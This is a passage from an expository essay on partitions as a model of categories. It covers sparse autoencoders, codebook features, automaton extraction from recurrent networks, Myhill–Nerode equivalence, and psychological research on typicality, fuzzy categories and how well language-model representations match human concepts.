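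SAEs have done poorly at some practical tasks. Peng and colleagues describe an evaluation on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A classifier trained on SAE features did no better than one trained directly on the activations. This is unsurprising, because the SAE's reconstruction leaves out some of the information in the activations. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for. Clustering is also useful in that situation, so the failures on known concepts matter less here.

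### Codebook features

An SAE describes a network after training and may miss something the network uses. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) change the network itself. They insert a codebook, a list of learned vectors called codes, after some of the network's components. The codebook replaces each activation with the sum of the k codes closest to it in direction. They then continue training so that the network adapts.

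When k is 1, the codes partition the activations at that point, and every activation in a cell becomes the same vector. The component can't pass on differences within a cell, so the network treats its members as the same there.

Their main test used a machine with 100 numbered states. From each state, the machine moves to one of ten others at random. The network received only the digits of the state numbers, such as 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9 for states 18, 00 and 39, and had to predict the next digit. Individual codes came to stand for individual states, and as state detectors they were right 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. Replacing one state's codes with another's in several layers shifted the network's predictions almost entirely to those for the new state.

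The price was accuracy:

| Codebooks placed after | Active codes (k) | Valid moves in generated sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original network) | – | 96.8% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 96.4% |
| Attention heads and feedforward blocks | 1 | 63.7% |
| Attention heads and feedforward blocks | 16 | 91.5% |
| Attention heads and feedforward blocks | 128 | 95.8% |

The detection figures come from the version in the third row, so the clearest partition came from a network that had lost about a third of its ability to make valid moves. Allowing 128 codes at once restored nearly all of that ability but made each activation a mixture of 128 codes. In a language model with 410 million parameters, using eight codes per attention head reduced the accuracy of next-token predictions from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the level of an ordinary model less than half the size. Tamkin and colleagues could still use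 the codes to steer this model. Switching on the codes for football raised the share of texts that mentioned it from 7.5% to 95%.

### Sorting the steps of reasoning

Some recent work uses very few features, which brings SAEs closer to clustering. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, first posted in October 2025, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) sorted the sentences that reasoning models write while solving problems. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained SAEs on these averages, using between 5 and 50 features, three of which could be active at once. For each model, 12,102 exam questions yielded about 430,000 sentences. A language model then named each feature from its example sentences, giving names such as "Arithmetic Computation", "Problem Restatement" and "Answer Declaration".

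Other language models graded each set of categories on whether the descriptions picked out the right sentences, how well sentences fitted their categories, and whether the categories differed in meaning. Scores rose with the number of categories but levelled off at around 10 to 20. A person also labelled 15 of the features without seeing the automatic labels. Eight of the person's labels matched the automatic ones fully and six partly. The person tended to describe the subject ("Calculate physical properties") where the model described the function ("Applying Known Formulas"). Venhoff and colleagues prefer labels that describe function, but the sentences evidently supported both readings.

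They report that the categories are stable. They trained the 15-feature SAE five times from different random starting points, and on average 93% of the features matched between any two runs, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large SAEs. Two features counted as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.7. However, they also report in an appendix that the cosine similarities between different categories of the same SAE were consistently near 1. If that was also true of the SAE in this test, many features would have matched whatever they represented, and the 93% would be weak evidence of stability.

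It is also unclear whether such features respond to reasoning or only to its typical wording. The description of "Algebraic Manipulation Steps" lists "Substituting" and "Simplifying" among its signals. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this for ordinary, larger SAEs in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They selected features that were much more active on reasoning than on other text, and inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into text without any reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and data, this activated 45% to 90% of the features. For the remaining features they examined, a language model could write text without reasoning that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not.

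Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this, which they prove for a simplified case. Limiting the active codes makes a word like "wait", which is the same every time, easier to represent than reasoning, which takes a different form in each problem.

Venhoff and colleagues have one piece of evidence that does not rest on wording alone. They used the categories to decide how to steer a model without reasoning training, and this closed about 77% of the gap between it and two reasoning models on mathematics problems. Randomly chosen categories closed 20% to 28%. They chose the category at each token by taking the most active feature, which turned the overlapping features back into a partition.

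### Concepts that vary continuously

In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for concepts such as years, colours and temperatures lie along curves and surfaces rather than in separate groups, with similar values close together. The activations for the days of the week form a loop. If we move an activation gradually from the region for Wednesday to the region for Thursday, the model's predictions also change gradually.

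Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, asked how SAEs represent these shapes, which they call manifolds. One possibility, which they call capture, is that a small, fixed group of features covers the whole shape, and the features' strengths give the position on it, as latitude and longitude do on a map. The alternative is tiling, in which each feature responds to one part of the shape. If the parts hardly overlap, tiling amounts to a partition.

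Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens, with 64, 128 or 256 features active at once. For each concept, they added features one at a time and measured how much of the shape the selected features could reconstruct. The reconstruction kept improving well after there were as many features as the shape has dimensions, which is about where it should stop under capture. The features responded to limited regions, but the regions overlapped and many features were redundant, so they provided neither a compact set of coordinates nor a clean set of cells. The researchers call this mixture "dilution".

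Some of the features for years responded to the last digit, so they were active for every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade. These are roughly the remainder and the quotient after division by 10, two of the seed functions in information lattice learning. Neither identifies a year alone, but their join does. Someone who looked at only one of these features would see a strange set of years, such as 1953, 1963 and 1973, and might miss that the feature is part of a system for representing dates.

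Bhalla and colleagues looked for features that belong together by checking which ones tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This recovered the groups for colours and temperature and revealed a new one, for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They consider the method a workaround, because features with mixed roles make the pattern less clear.

Another response is to return to regions but also record positions within them. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) start from k-means centres and fit a "mixture of factor analyzers" with up to 32,000 regions. Each region has a centre and ten directions in which its members vary. The model describes an activation by the regions it probably belongs to and its position along their directions. For example, one region in Llama covers films, and its directions separate genres, which a partition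 would not distinguish within the region.

In most settings, moving activations towards the centres of regions steered the models better than using SAE features, often scoring about twice as high. Shafran and colleagues found that, on average, 75% of the SAE features active on a token had no clear connection to the token's context. But broad concepts such as emotions spread over several neighbouring regions, so a region is often only part of what a person would call a concept.

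### When two histories are equivalent

The methods so far all depend on a measure of similarity or a limit on the number of codes, and there is usually no independent way to check whether two activations should count as the same. Sequences that follow known rules do allow such a check, because two prefixes (beginnings of a sequence) should count as the same if the rules allow exactly the same continuations after both.

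Suppose some sequences of symbols are valid and the rest are not. Prefixes u and v are equivalent if, for every continuation w, the sequence uw is valid exactly when vw is. This is Myhill–Nerode equivalence, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode developed in the 1950s.

Take a lift in a building with four floors. It starts on floor 1, and each symbol moves it up (U) or down (D) by one floor. A sequence is valid if the lift never has to leave the building. The equivalence classes are the four floors, plus one class for sequences that have already gone wrong:

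| Class | Some of its prefixes | After U | After D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor 1 | empty, UD, UUDD | Floor 2 | Invalid |
| Floor 2 | U, UDU, UUD | Floor 3 | Floor 1 |
| Floor 3 | UU, UUUD | Floor 4 | Floor 2 |
| Floor 4 | UUU, UUUDU | Invalid | Floor 3 |
| Invalid | D, UUUU | Invalid | Invalid |

UUD and U are equivalent because both leave the lift on floor 2, where the same continuations are valid. U and UU are not equivalent, because the continuation UU is valid after U but not after UU.

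The last two columns are possible because equivalent prefixes stay equivalent when we append the same symbol to both. If some w distinguishes ua from va, then aw distinguishes u from v. The class and the next symbol therefore determine the next class, so the classes and the moves between them form a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. The grouping {C,D} in the repeating tune C, D, E lacked this property because C and D lead to different cells.

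The Myhill–Nerode partition is also the coarsest one that lets an automaton judge validity correctly. If a correct automaton puts two prefixes in the same state, it gives both the same judgment after any continuation, so they are equivalent. Its partition must therefore be the Myhill–Nerode partition or a finer one, and it cannot have fewer states than the Myhill–Nerode partition has cells. We don't have to choose the number of clusters, and for any two cells we can give a continuation that is valid after the prefixes in one but not the other.

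Some rules have infinitely many classes. With balanced brackets, each number of opening brackets needs a different ending and so belongs to a different class. No finite automaton can therefore check whether brackets balance.

### Extracting an automaton from a network

A recurrent network processes a sequence one symbol at a time and stores information about the symbols so far in a list of numbers, its state. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used distinguishing continuations to turn such a network into an automaton. They started from L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* checks whether particular sequences are valid, and groups prefixes that give the same results for every continuation tried so far.

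In the lift example, if L\* tested only the continuations U and D, it would group floors 2 and 3 together, since both moves are valid from either floor. The resulting automaton would misclassify some longer sequence, and that counterexample would lead L\* to add a continuation that separates the two floors.

Weiss and colleagues use the network to answer the questions about validity. They look for counterexamples by comparing the proposed automaton with a partition of the network's states, which is very coarse at first. If the two classify a sequence differently, the researchers run the network on it to see which is wrong. A sequence that the automaton misclassified becomes a counterexample for L\*. If the partition was too coarse, they split one of its cells, so the clusters become finer only where the network's behaviour requires it.

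The method accurately recovered small automata from networks trained on simple formal languages. It also exposed errors in a network trained to recognize simplified email addresses. That network had made no mistakes on its training or test data, but the search for counterexamples quickly found short strings that it misclassified. The extracted automaton describes what the network does, so it can reveal where the network departs from the intended rules.

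### Do sequence models treat equivalent states alike?

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned Myhill–Nerode equivalence into two tests. If two prefixes lead to the same state, a model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, the model should distinguish them by which continuations it accepts after each. In the lift example, the first test would compare U with UUD, and the second would compare U with UU.

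They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination. Nearly all the turns the models proposed were legal, which would normally suggest that they had learned the map. But models trained on efficient routes did badly on both new tests. They often accepted different continuations after two routes to the same place. The street maps reconstructed from these models' routes contained impossible streets. When the researchers forced a detour at about 1% of turns, the share of valid trips for the model trained on shortest routes fell from nearly all to about two thirds.

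A model trained on random walks through the city did much better. Random walks reach the same intersection in many more ways, so training on them more strongly favors treating different histories as the same. All these models learned only from directions, so the results may not carry over to general-purpose language models.

Checking only the next move is a weak test because many states allow the same moves. A model that treated floors 2 and 3 of the lift as the same state would never produce an illegal next move from either, since U and D are legal on both floors. Its error would appear only in sequences of two or more moves.

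*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this kind of confusion by giving trained models small new tasks. Suppose we teach a model of the lift to answer "red" after the prefix U. If it groups histories by floor, it should also answer "red" after UUD, but have no particular tendency to do so after UU. For the board game Othello, the models tended to give similar answers for different positions with the same legal next moves. They had learned something closer to the partition by next moves, which is coarser than the partition by state. A transformer trained on planetary orbits predicted the planets' paths well, but after further training to predict forces, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravitation.

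## How the cells of a partition differ from human categories

As in any partition, the cells in the lift example have sharp boundaries, and all members of a cell count equally. Most categories in everyday speech have neither property. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin is, and they disagree about whether bookends are furniture. Many also say that a car seat is a chair and that chairs are furniture, but that a car seat is not furniture.

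### Better and worse members

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch began to measure typicality in the 1970s by asking people how good an example each item was of its category. In her 1973 data, the robin is a typical bird and the bat an atypical one. In her 1975 ratings, which cover 552 items in ten categories, the orange ranks above the squash as a fruit.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, explain these ratings by shared attributes. A typical member shares many attributes with other members of its category and few with members of neighbouring categories. No attribute has to belong to every member. Rosch and Mervis also created artificial categories and found that people most easily learned and recognized the items with the strongest family resemblance.

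A category can have a sharp boundary even if some members are more typical than others. A penguin is a poor example of a bird, but everyone who knows about penguins agrees that it is one. In 1983, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman found that people rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though they know that a whole number is either odd or not. The cell {1,3,5} therefore has the right boundary but omits the ranking of its members by typicality.

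Other categories have no agreed boundary. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, and repeated the questions in a second session. The students agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not. On intermediate items such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their answers between sessions. No single partition can match such answers, because it must place bookends either inside the furniture category or outside it.

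Hampton, Dubois and Yeh found that people's judgements were no more all-or-nothing when they classified things in a technical context, which called for precision, than in a practical one.

### Car seats, chairs and furniture

Cells have to nest, so if the cell of chairs lies inside a coarser cell of furniture, every chair is furniture. Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, tested whether people's judgements follow this pattern.

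In his first experiment, 20 students rated whether 80 objects were furniture and whether they belonged to narrower categories such as chair, bed and lamp. They also rated whether chairs, beds and lamps are furniture. Ten students judged a car seat to be a chair but not furniture, and eight judged it to be both. Thirteen judged a ski lift's chair to be a chair but not furniture.

Among students who counted the narrower category as furniture, 22% of the judgements were intransitive in this way. A second experiment, with 22 students and eight broad categories, gave 21%. Of the 15 students who classed clocks as furniture, 14 said that Big Ben was a clock but not furniture. Hampton chose the objects hoping that about a quarter of the answers would be intransitive, so these percentages show that the pattern exists but do not measure how common it is in ordinary thought.

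Some of the answers could come from words with two meanings. A car headlight may be a "lamp" in a different sense from a desk lamp, in which case students who kept to the household sense should have denied that the headlight was a lamp. Hampton checked the 44 objects on which students were most divided. Among the answers that did not break the chain of category membership, 230 rejected the object from both categories, as this explanation predicts, but 232 accepted it in both. Double meanings can therefore account for only about half of these objects.

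Hampton concludes that people take "chairs are furniture" to mean that chairs are typically furniture. The students in the second experiment rated such statements again after seeing the awkward objects and did not change their minds. He explains the pattern by overlapping attributes. A car seat has a back and people sit on it, which is enough to make it a chair. But it has no legs and does not stand in a home, the two attributes that are enough to make chairs furniture.

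### Why similarity does not give cells

The same thing happens with similarity. Suppose we paint six cards in shades from red to orange, in steps so small that nobody can tell a card from its neighbour, but people can easily tell card 1 from card 6. "Looks the same as" is then reflexive and symmetric but not transitive, like the relation "differs by at most one from" on the faces of a die.

A tolerance relation is reflexive and symmetric but need not be transitive, so every equivalence relation is also a tolerance relation. The counterpart of a cell is a block, a set in which every two members are related and no outside element is related to all of them. If there are six cards numbered 1 to 6 and only neighbouring cards look the same, the blocks are {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4}, {4,5} and {5,6}. These blocks cover all the cards but overlap. The blocks of a tolerance relation form a partition only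 when the relation is transitive.

We can force a partition onto the cards in two ways, both with odd results. If we follow the links, as we did to find a meet, all six cards end up in one cell, so red and orange count as the same. If we cut the chain, for example between cards 3 and 4, we separate two cards that nobody can tell apart.

Keeping the overlapping blocks avoids both problems, but we lose the rules. The probabilities of a rule add up to 1 only because every element is in exactly one cell. If the cards are equally likely, each of the five overlapping blocks has a probability of 1/3, and the total is 5/3. Learning that a card is in {2,3} also doesn't tell us that it is outside {3,4}.

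### Categories that do behave like cells

Some human categories fit the definition of a partition well. Every chess piece is a king, queen, rook, bishop, knight or pawn, with no borderline cases. Every key on a piano belongs to one pitch class. In many countries, people are legally minors until their eighteenth birthday and adults from then on, although they mature gradually.

Some human categories have sharp boundaries because people set them by rule. Courts need a yes or a no, so the law sets a cutoff in what is really a gradual change. Conventional musical notation likewise cannot represent a pitch halfway between C and C sharp, although a violinist can play it.

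Information lattice learning does well on Bach's chorales partly because composers and editors had already sorted the sounds into notes, and much of music theory consists of definitions based on those notes. Its success with written music is therefore weak evidence about how it would handle categories such as "bird" or "furniture", which people used before anyone defined them.

### Do language models form human categories?

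In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, LeCun and colleagues (2025) compared human categories with clusters from more than 40 models. Most were language models, which ranged from about 300 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers combined Rosch's two data sets with McCloskey and Glucksberg's to get 1,049 items in 34 categories.

They took the list of numbers each model uses to represent each item, both from the input stage, where a word has the same list in any sentence, and from later layers. They ran k-means on each data set, with k set to the number of human categories, and averaged the results over 100 random starts. They compared the clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which measures how much knowing one grouping reveals about the other. AMI is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when the groupings are identical.

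A small example gives a sense of the scale. Suppose a model places six animals on a line:

| Robin | Sparrow | Penguin | Salmon | Trout | Cod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

With two clusters, k-means groups the robin with the sparrow and the penguin with the fish. The mutual information of two partitions is the sum of their entropies minus the entropy of their join, here 0.92 + 1 − 1.46 = 0.46 bits. Random clusters of the same sizes would average 0.18 bits, and the largest possible value, taken as the average of the two entropies, is 0.96. The adjusted mutual information (AMI) is therefore (0.46 − 0.18)/(0.96 − 0.18), or about 0.36. In a set this small, misplacing one animal lowers the score a lot.

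Shani and colleagues report AMI scores of about 0.45 to 0.55, and 0.60 for BERT-large. The clusters match human categories much better than chance but far from perfectly. BERT-large has only 340 million parameters, so size does not explain the differences between models.

The exact level of agreement is uncertain because a table in the appendix gives much lower scores for the input stage, between 0.16 and 0.27 for BERT-large and at most 0.29 for any model listed. But that table may be wrong, since it also contains negative values of normalized mutual information, which cannot be negative.

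To test typicality, Shani and colleagues measured how closely the model's numbers for an item, such as "robin", pointed in the same direction as its numbers for the category name, "bird". They then compared the ranking of the items with people's ratings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relation. Here are some of the results for the input stage:

| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg |
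|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion) | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Text half of CLIP | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Most of the modern language models scored below 0.2. Word2Vec, a simple 2013 method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, did better than nearly all of them. So did the text half of CLIP, which learns to match captions with pictures. The layers whose clusters agreed best with human categories were often worse at typicality. BERT-large fell from 0.38 to −0.12 on the smallest data set.

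This table's caption describes the measure as an item's similarity to the centre of its cluster, which differs from the main text. The caption also states that higher human scores mean less typical items. If this is literally true, a positive correlation would mean that models put the least typical items nearest the centre. Shani and colleagues probably reversed the scale before computing the correlations, but the description doesn't make this clear.

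These tests also measure only the positions of words in a model's internal space. A model may correctly answer whether a robin or a penguin is the more typical bird even if its input numbers do not rank birds by typicality.

### Are the models' categories more efficient?

Shani and colleagues draw a further conclusion, that language models compress information more efficiently than people do. They score a grouping C of items X by

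L = complexity + β × distortion,

and treat a lower score as better. They set β, the weight on distortion, to 1. The two terms are

complexity = log₂ n − (1/n) Σ n_c log₂ n_c,

distortion = (1/n) Σ n_c σ_c²,

where n is the number of items, n_c is the number in cluster c, and σ_c² is the average squared distance from the cluster's members to its centre. The complexity is the number of bits we learn about an item from hearing its cluster. It equals the entropy of the rule on the partition when all items are equally likely. The distortion measures how spread out the clusters are.

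The k-means clusters had lower scores than the human categories in every comparison. Shani and colleagues take this to mean that models favour statistical compression, while people favour rich meaning and flexible reasoning. They add that human categories are less efficient only "by our measures".

This result is hard to avoid with this measure. Distortion is the total squared distance from items to their cluster centres, divided by n, and k-means works by reducing that total. Human categories have no coordinates, so their distortion has to be computed from the items' positions in a model's space. The measure therefore compares a grouping that an algorithm fitted to that space with one that people made without reference to it.

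The six animals illustrate the problem:

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and fish | 1.00 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| k-means | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.83 |

The k-means grouping scores twice as well because it puts the penguin with the fish. For a given number of clusters, the best k-means solution can never have more distortion than the human categories.

The complexity term may favour the clusters too. For a fixed number of groups, complexity is highest when the groups are equal in size. Rosch's 1973 study had 48 items in eight categories. If each category had six items, their complexity was 3 bits, the maximum for eight groups. The equal sizes would reflect how Rosch chose her lists, since a language is unlikely to have as many words for birds as for furniture.

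The difference in scores shows that the human categories are not the tightest clusters in the model's space, but the AMI scores already showed that the two groupings differ. Shani and colleagues also found no significant relation between L and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, across 13 models. From this they suggest that the apparent inefficiency of human categories serves flexible thinking. A comparison between models gives little support for this, because it provides no evidence about what makes people's thinking flexible.

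### Efficiency in a human space

Research on colour words comes to the opposite conclusion about people. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, found that the colour vocabularies of many languages are close to the best possible compromise between simplicity and accuracy. They score a vocabulary by

I(M;W) − β I(W;U),

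where a lower score is better. M is what the speaker has in mind, W is the word, and U is the colour itself. The first term counts the bits that words carry about the speaker's meaning, which is the cost of a complex vocabulary. The second counts the bits that a listener gets about the colour. By varying β, we can trace the best possible accuracy at each level of complexity.

This method measures accuracy by what a listener learns about something outside the grouping. It also represents the speaker's meaning in a colour space designed to reflect how people see colour differences. Human categories are efficient in that space, but Shani and colleagues found them inefficient in a space derived from models. So the efficiency of human categories depends heavily on whether the measure of similarity comes from people or from models. The colour results do not directly rebut Shani and colleagues'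 finding, because they concern different categories as well as a different measure.

Soft boundaries can be efficient by this standard. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) reports that the colour work gave a theoretical reason why inconsistent naming of borderline cases may be efficient, and extends the approach to household containers and animals. The formula allows a speaker to choose words probabilistically, so a partition is only one of many possible kinds of vocabulary.

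*Evolution and compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2025) applied the same measure to 39 models by asking them to name 330 standard colours. Many models produced a simpler colour-naming system than that of English. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to the English system.

Four models then received examples of invented colour words. The first examples grouped colours at random, and each model's answers became the examples for its next round. The prompts didn't mention that the numbers stood for colours. All four models moved towards efficient systems that resembled human ones, but three settled on simple systems, and only Gemini covered the range of complexity found in human languages. A model can therefore arrive at human-like colour categories under the right conditions, even though clustering its input numbers with k-means recovers categories such as "furniture" only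 roughly.

### Rough sets

Since cells fit many human categories badly, researchers have proposed several ways to adapt them. Rough sets, which the computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak introduced, keep the partition but allow a category to cut across its cells. Suppose we know two attributes of six objects, and one person has told us which of them are furniture:

| Object | Found in homes | Has legs | Furniture |
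|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Table | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bookcase | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bookends | Yes | No | No |
| Car seat | No | No | No |
| Headlight | No | No | No |

Objects with the same attributes form a cell, so the cells are {chair, table}, {bookcase, bookends} and {car seat, headlight}. No union of these cells equals the set of furniture, {chair, table, bookcase}. We can still approximate it from both sides:

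- The lower approximation is the union of the cells that lie entirely inside the category. Here it is {chair, table}, the objects that are certainly furniture.
- The upper approximation is the union of the cells that contain at least one member. It adds the bookcase and the bookends, which could be furniture as far as the attributes tell us.

The boundary region, {bookcase, bookends}, contains the items that are in the upper approximation but not the lower one. Pawlak's accuracy measure divides the size of the lower approximation by the size of the upper one, which gives 2/4, or 0.5.

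This is an honest way to report what we can't determine from a set of attributes, and a reader can check every step. But it describes a different kind of uncertainty from the one McCloskey and Glucksberg found. Adding the attribute "stands on the floor" puts the bookcase and the bookends in different cells, which removes the boundary region and raises the accuracy to 1. The students already knew what bookends were like, so more attributes would not have settled their disagreement.

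The boundary region also depends on which verdict we use. If the same person says in a second session that bookends are furniture, the boundary region again disappears, although the attributes are the same. Rough sets also have sharp divisions between the certain members, the boundary and the certain non-members.

### Degrees of membership

Fuzzy sets, which Lotfi Zadeh proposed in 1965, give every item a degree of membership between 0 and 1. In the category "furniture", a chair could have degree 1, bookends 0.5 and a cucumber 0. These degrees represent borderline cases directly, but someone has to supply them and decide how to combine them.

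In Zadeh's system, "and" takes the smaller of two degrees, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts the degree from 1. If bookends are furniture to degree 0.5, they are also "furniture or not furniture" and "furniture and not furniture" to degree 0.5, although the first should be fully true of everything and the second true of nothing. Hampton cites 1981 work by Osherson and Smith that found a series of such inconsistencies when psychologists applied fuzzy sets to everyday concepts.

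Degrees of membership could explain why a car seat counts as a chair and a chair counts as furniture, but a car seat doesn't count as furniture. If each of the two links has a strength of 0.7, multiplying them gives 0.49, which is below a threshold of 0.5. But Hampton points out that under this rule an item would always be less typical of a broader category, and he knows of no evidence for that.

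A more natural choice for probabilistic rules is to treat the degree as the probability that a person would put the item in the category. Let m(C | x) be this probability for item x and category C, with the probabilities for each item adding up to 1. The rule becomes

r(C) = Σ p(x) m(C | x), summed over all items x.

If 60% of a shop's stock is chairs and 40% is bookends, and everyone calls chairs furniture but only half of people call bookends furniture, the rule gives furniture a probability of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. An ordinary partition is the special case in which every membership value m is 0 or 1.

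However, the rule becomes harder to interpret. The figure of 0.8 could also describe a very different shop, in which 80% of the stock is chairs and 20% is cucumbers. The rule no longer distinguishes uncertainty about what the goods are from uncertainty about what the word covers.

The lattice also loses some of its structure when membership is probabilistic. Joining a partition with itself changes nothing, because learning an item's cell twice adds no information. A second person's label, however, does add information under probabilistic membership. If one person calls an item furniture and another disagrees, we can guess that it is a borderline case, which we couldn't infer from either label alone. Combining two such groupings therefore requires assumptions about how people's answers are related, whereas the join of two partitions depends only on their cells.

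### Prototypes in a conceptual space

In a 2000 book, the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors represents concepts as regions of a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue or size. A concept's prototype, or best example, is a point in this space, and every other point belongs to the concept whose prototype is nearest.

Assigning each point to its nearest prototype produces a partition, apart from points equally close to two prototypes. Its cells are convex, like the clusters of k-means, which assigns points to centres in the same way.

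This construction keeps the cells and adds what they lack, because distance from the prototype can serve as a measure of typicality. It can also reproduce the car seat. Imagine a line that runs from household objects at 0 to vehicle parts at 10, with these positions:

| Question | Prototypes | Boundary | Car seat (at 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of object is it? | Chair at 4, wheel at 10 | 7 | Chair |
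| What is it part of? | Furniture at 2, vehicle equipment at 9 | 5.5 | Vehicle equipment |

The chair prototype, at 4, falls on the furniture side of the boundary in the second row. So a typical chair is furniture and a car seat is a chair, but a car seat is not furniture. The inference from car seat to chair to furniture fails even though every cell has a sharp edge, because the cell of chairs extends past the boundary of furniture. Neither partition is therefore coarser than the other.

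Judgements could be unstable because prototypes vary. If one person's furniture prototype is at 4 instead of 2, their boundary is at 6.5, and the car seat becomes furniture. A chair at 4 would be furniture with either prototype. Moving the prototypes slightly changes only the judgements near a boundary, which is the pattern McCloskey and Glucksberg observed.

This depends on having the right space. I chose the positions on the line to produce the result, and for most categories nobody knows what the dimensions should be. Requiring convex cells also excludes pitch classes, unless we first bend the line of pitches so that all the Cs land on the same point.

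In a later discussion of prototypes, Hampton objects that placing them in a space constrains them more than necessary. For example, distances in a space obey the triangle inequality, so if a car seat is close to a chair and the chair is close to the furniture prototype, the car seat can't be very far from that prototype. Similarity between real things may not work like this, because the car seat may resemble the chair in one respect and the chair may resemble the prototype in a completely different one.

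### Several partitions at once

Another reply, from information lattice learning, is to use several partitions. A penguin is in the cell of birds under one partition and in the cell of swimmers under another, so together the partitions can represent both that it is a bird and that it resembles a fish.

Several sharp partitions together can also produce degrees of typicality. Suppose we divide birds by whether they fly, whether they sing and whether they are small, and treat all three traits as usual for birds. The robin has all three, the eagle has one and the penguin has none. Counting the traits ranks the three birds roughly as people would, and is close to what Rosch and Mervis mean by family resemblance.

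Hampton's finding also fits this approach. The join of the partitions chair/not chair and furniture/not furniture has a cell for chairs that are not furniture, such as car seats, and a probabilistic rule can give that cell a small share. "Chairs are furniture" becomes a soft rule with exceptions, which agrees with Hampton's view that people mean chairs are typically furniture. Only a strict hierarchy, in which the partition by furniture is coarser than the partition by chairs, rules out such exceptions.

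I find this defence of partitions the most convincing, but it is incomplete. Someone still has to decide which partitions count towards typicality and how much weight each should have, and the published versions of information lattice learning do not do this. "Small" also has borderline cases, so dividing one vague category into several attributes may only move the vagueness to those attributes.

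Sparse autoencoders provide a partial test, because their features amount to many two-cell partitions. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) used these features to repeat the comparison with human categories, measuring the similarity of two words by the Jaccard index of their active features. If typicality comes from shared attributes and the features correspond to attributes that people use, "robin" should share more features with "bird" than "penguin" does.

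For most categories, the similarities had around zero correlation with human typicality, and their best match with human category boundaries was lower than the best from the model's ordinary input numbers. The similarities followed the model's internal geometry more closely than people's judgements.

Bolik and colleagues also examined what happens when a description becomes more specific. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should keep the features for "shovel" and add new ones. Large enough autoencoders did this on artificial data with known features. In a real language model, however, adding compatible adjectives switched off features that had been active for the noun alone. Bolik and colleagues describe this mismatch as substantial.

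The main results come from a very small model, with 270 million parameters, though Bolik and colleagues saw similar patterns in other models. The results also concern unlabeled features that a network learned. Partitions built from attributes that people name, such as "flies" and "sings", could well match human categories better. Rosch's ratings are now available in digital form and could be used to check this.

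## Choosing among the many possible partitions

Rosch's ratings could help us find attributes that reproduce the categories people already use, but they don't show whether those categories suit the purposes of a chemist or a program that looks for new concepts. Even the six faces of a die can be partitioned in 203 ways, and information lattice learning considers only the partitions that its designers' list of features and symmetries can generate. Such a list needs some justification besides its designers' taste.

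### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969, the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that any two things are equally similar if we measure similarity by the number of properties they share and count every subset of the things as a property. This is called the ugly duckling theorem because, by this measure, the duckling in Andersen's story is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

The six faces of a die have 64 subsets. Any two faces, such as 1 and 3 or 1 and 2, appear together in 2^4 = 16 of them, because each of the other four faces can be either included or left out. Faces 1 and 3 are both odd, while faces 1 and 2 both belong to {1,2,6}, and this count gives the two properties equal weight.

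To count the partitions in which faces 1 and 3 share a cell, we can treat the two faces as a single object. That leaves five objects, which have B(5) = 52 partitions. The same count applies to every pair, so any two faces share a cell in 52 of the 203 partitions, or about 26%.

Some objects are more similar than others only if we count some partitions and ignore others. Among the six partitions in the small lattice built from odd/even, small/large and pairs, faces 1 and 3 share a cell in four, faces 1 and 2 in three, and faces 1 and 6 in only one. Watanabe concluded that judgements of similarity depend on treating some subsets as better than others. Anyone who objects to his count because nobody regards {1,2,6} as a real property is already doing this.

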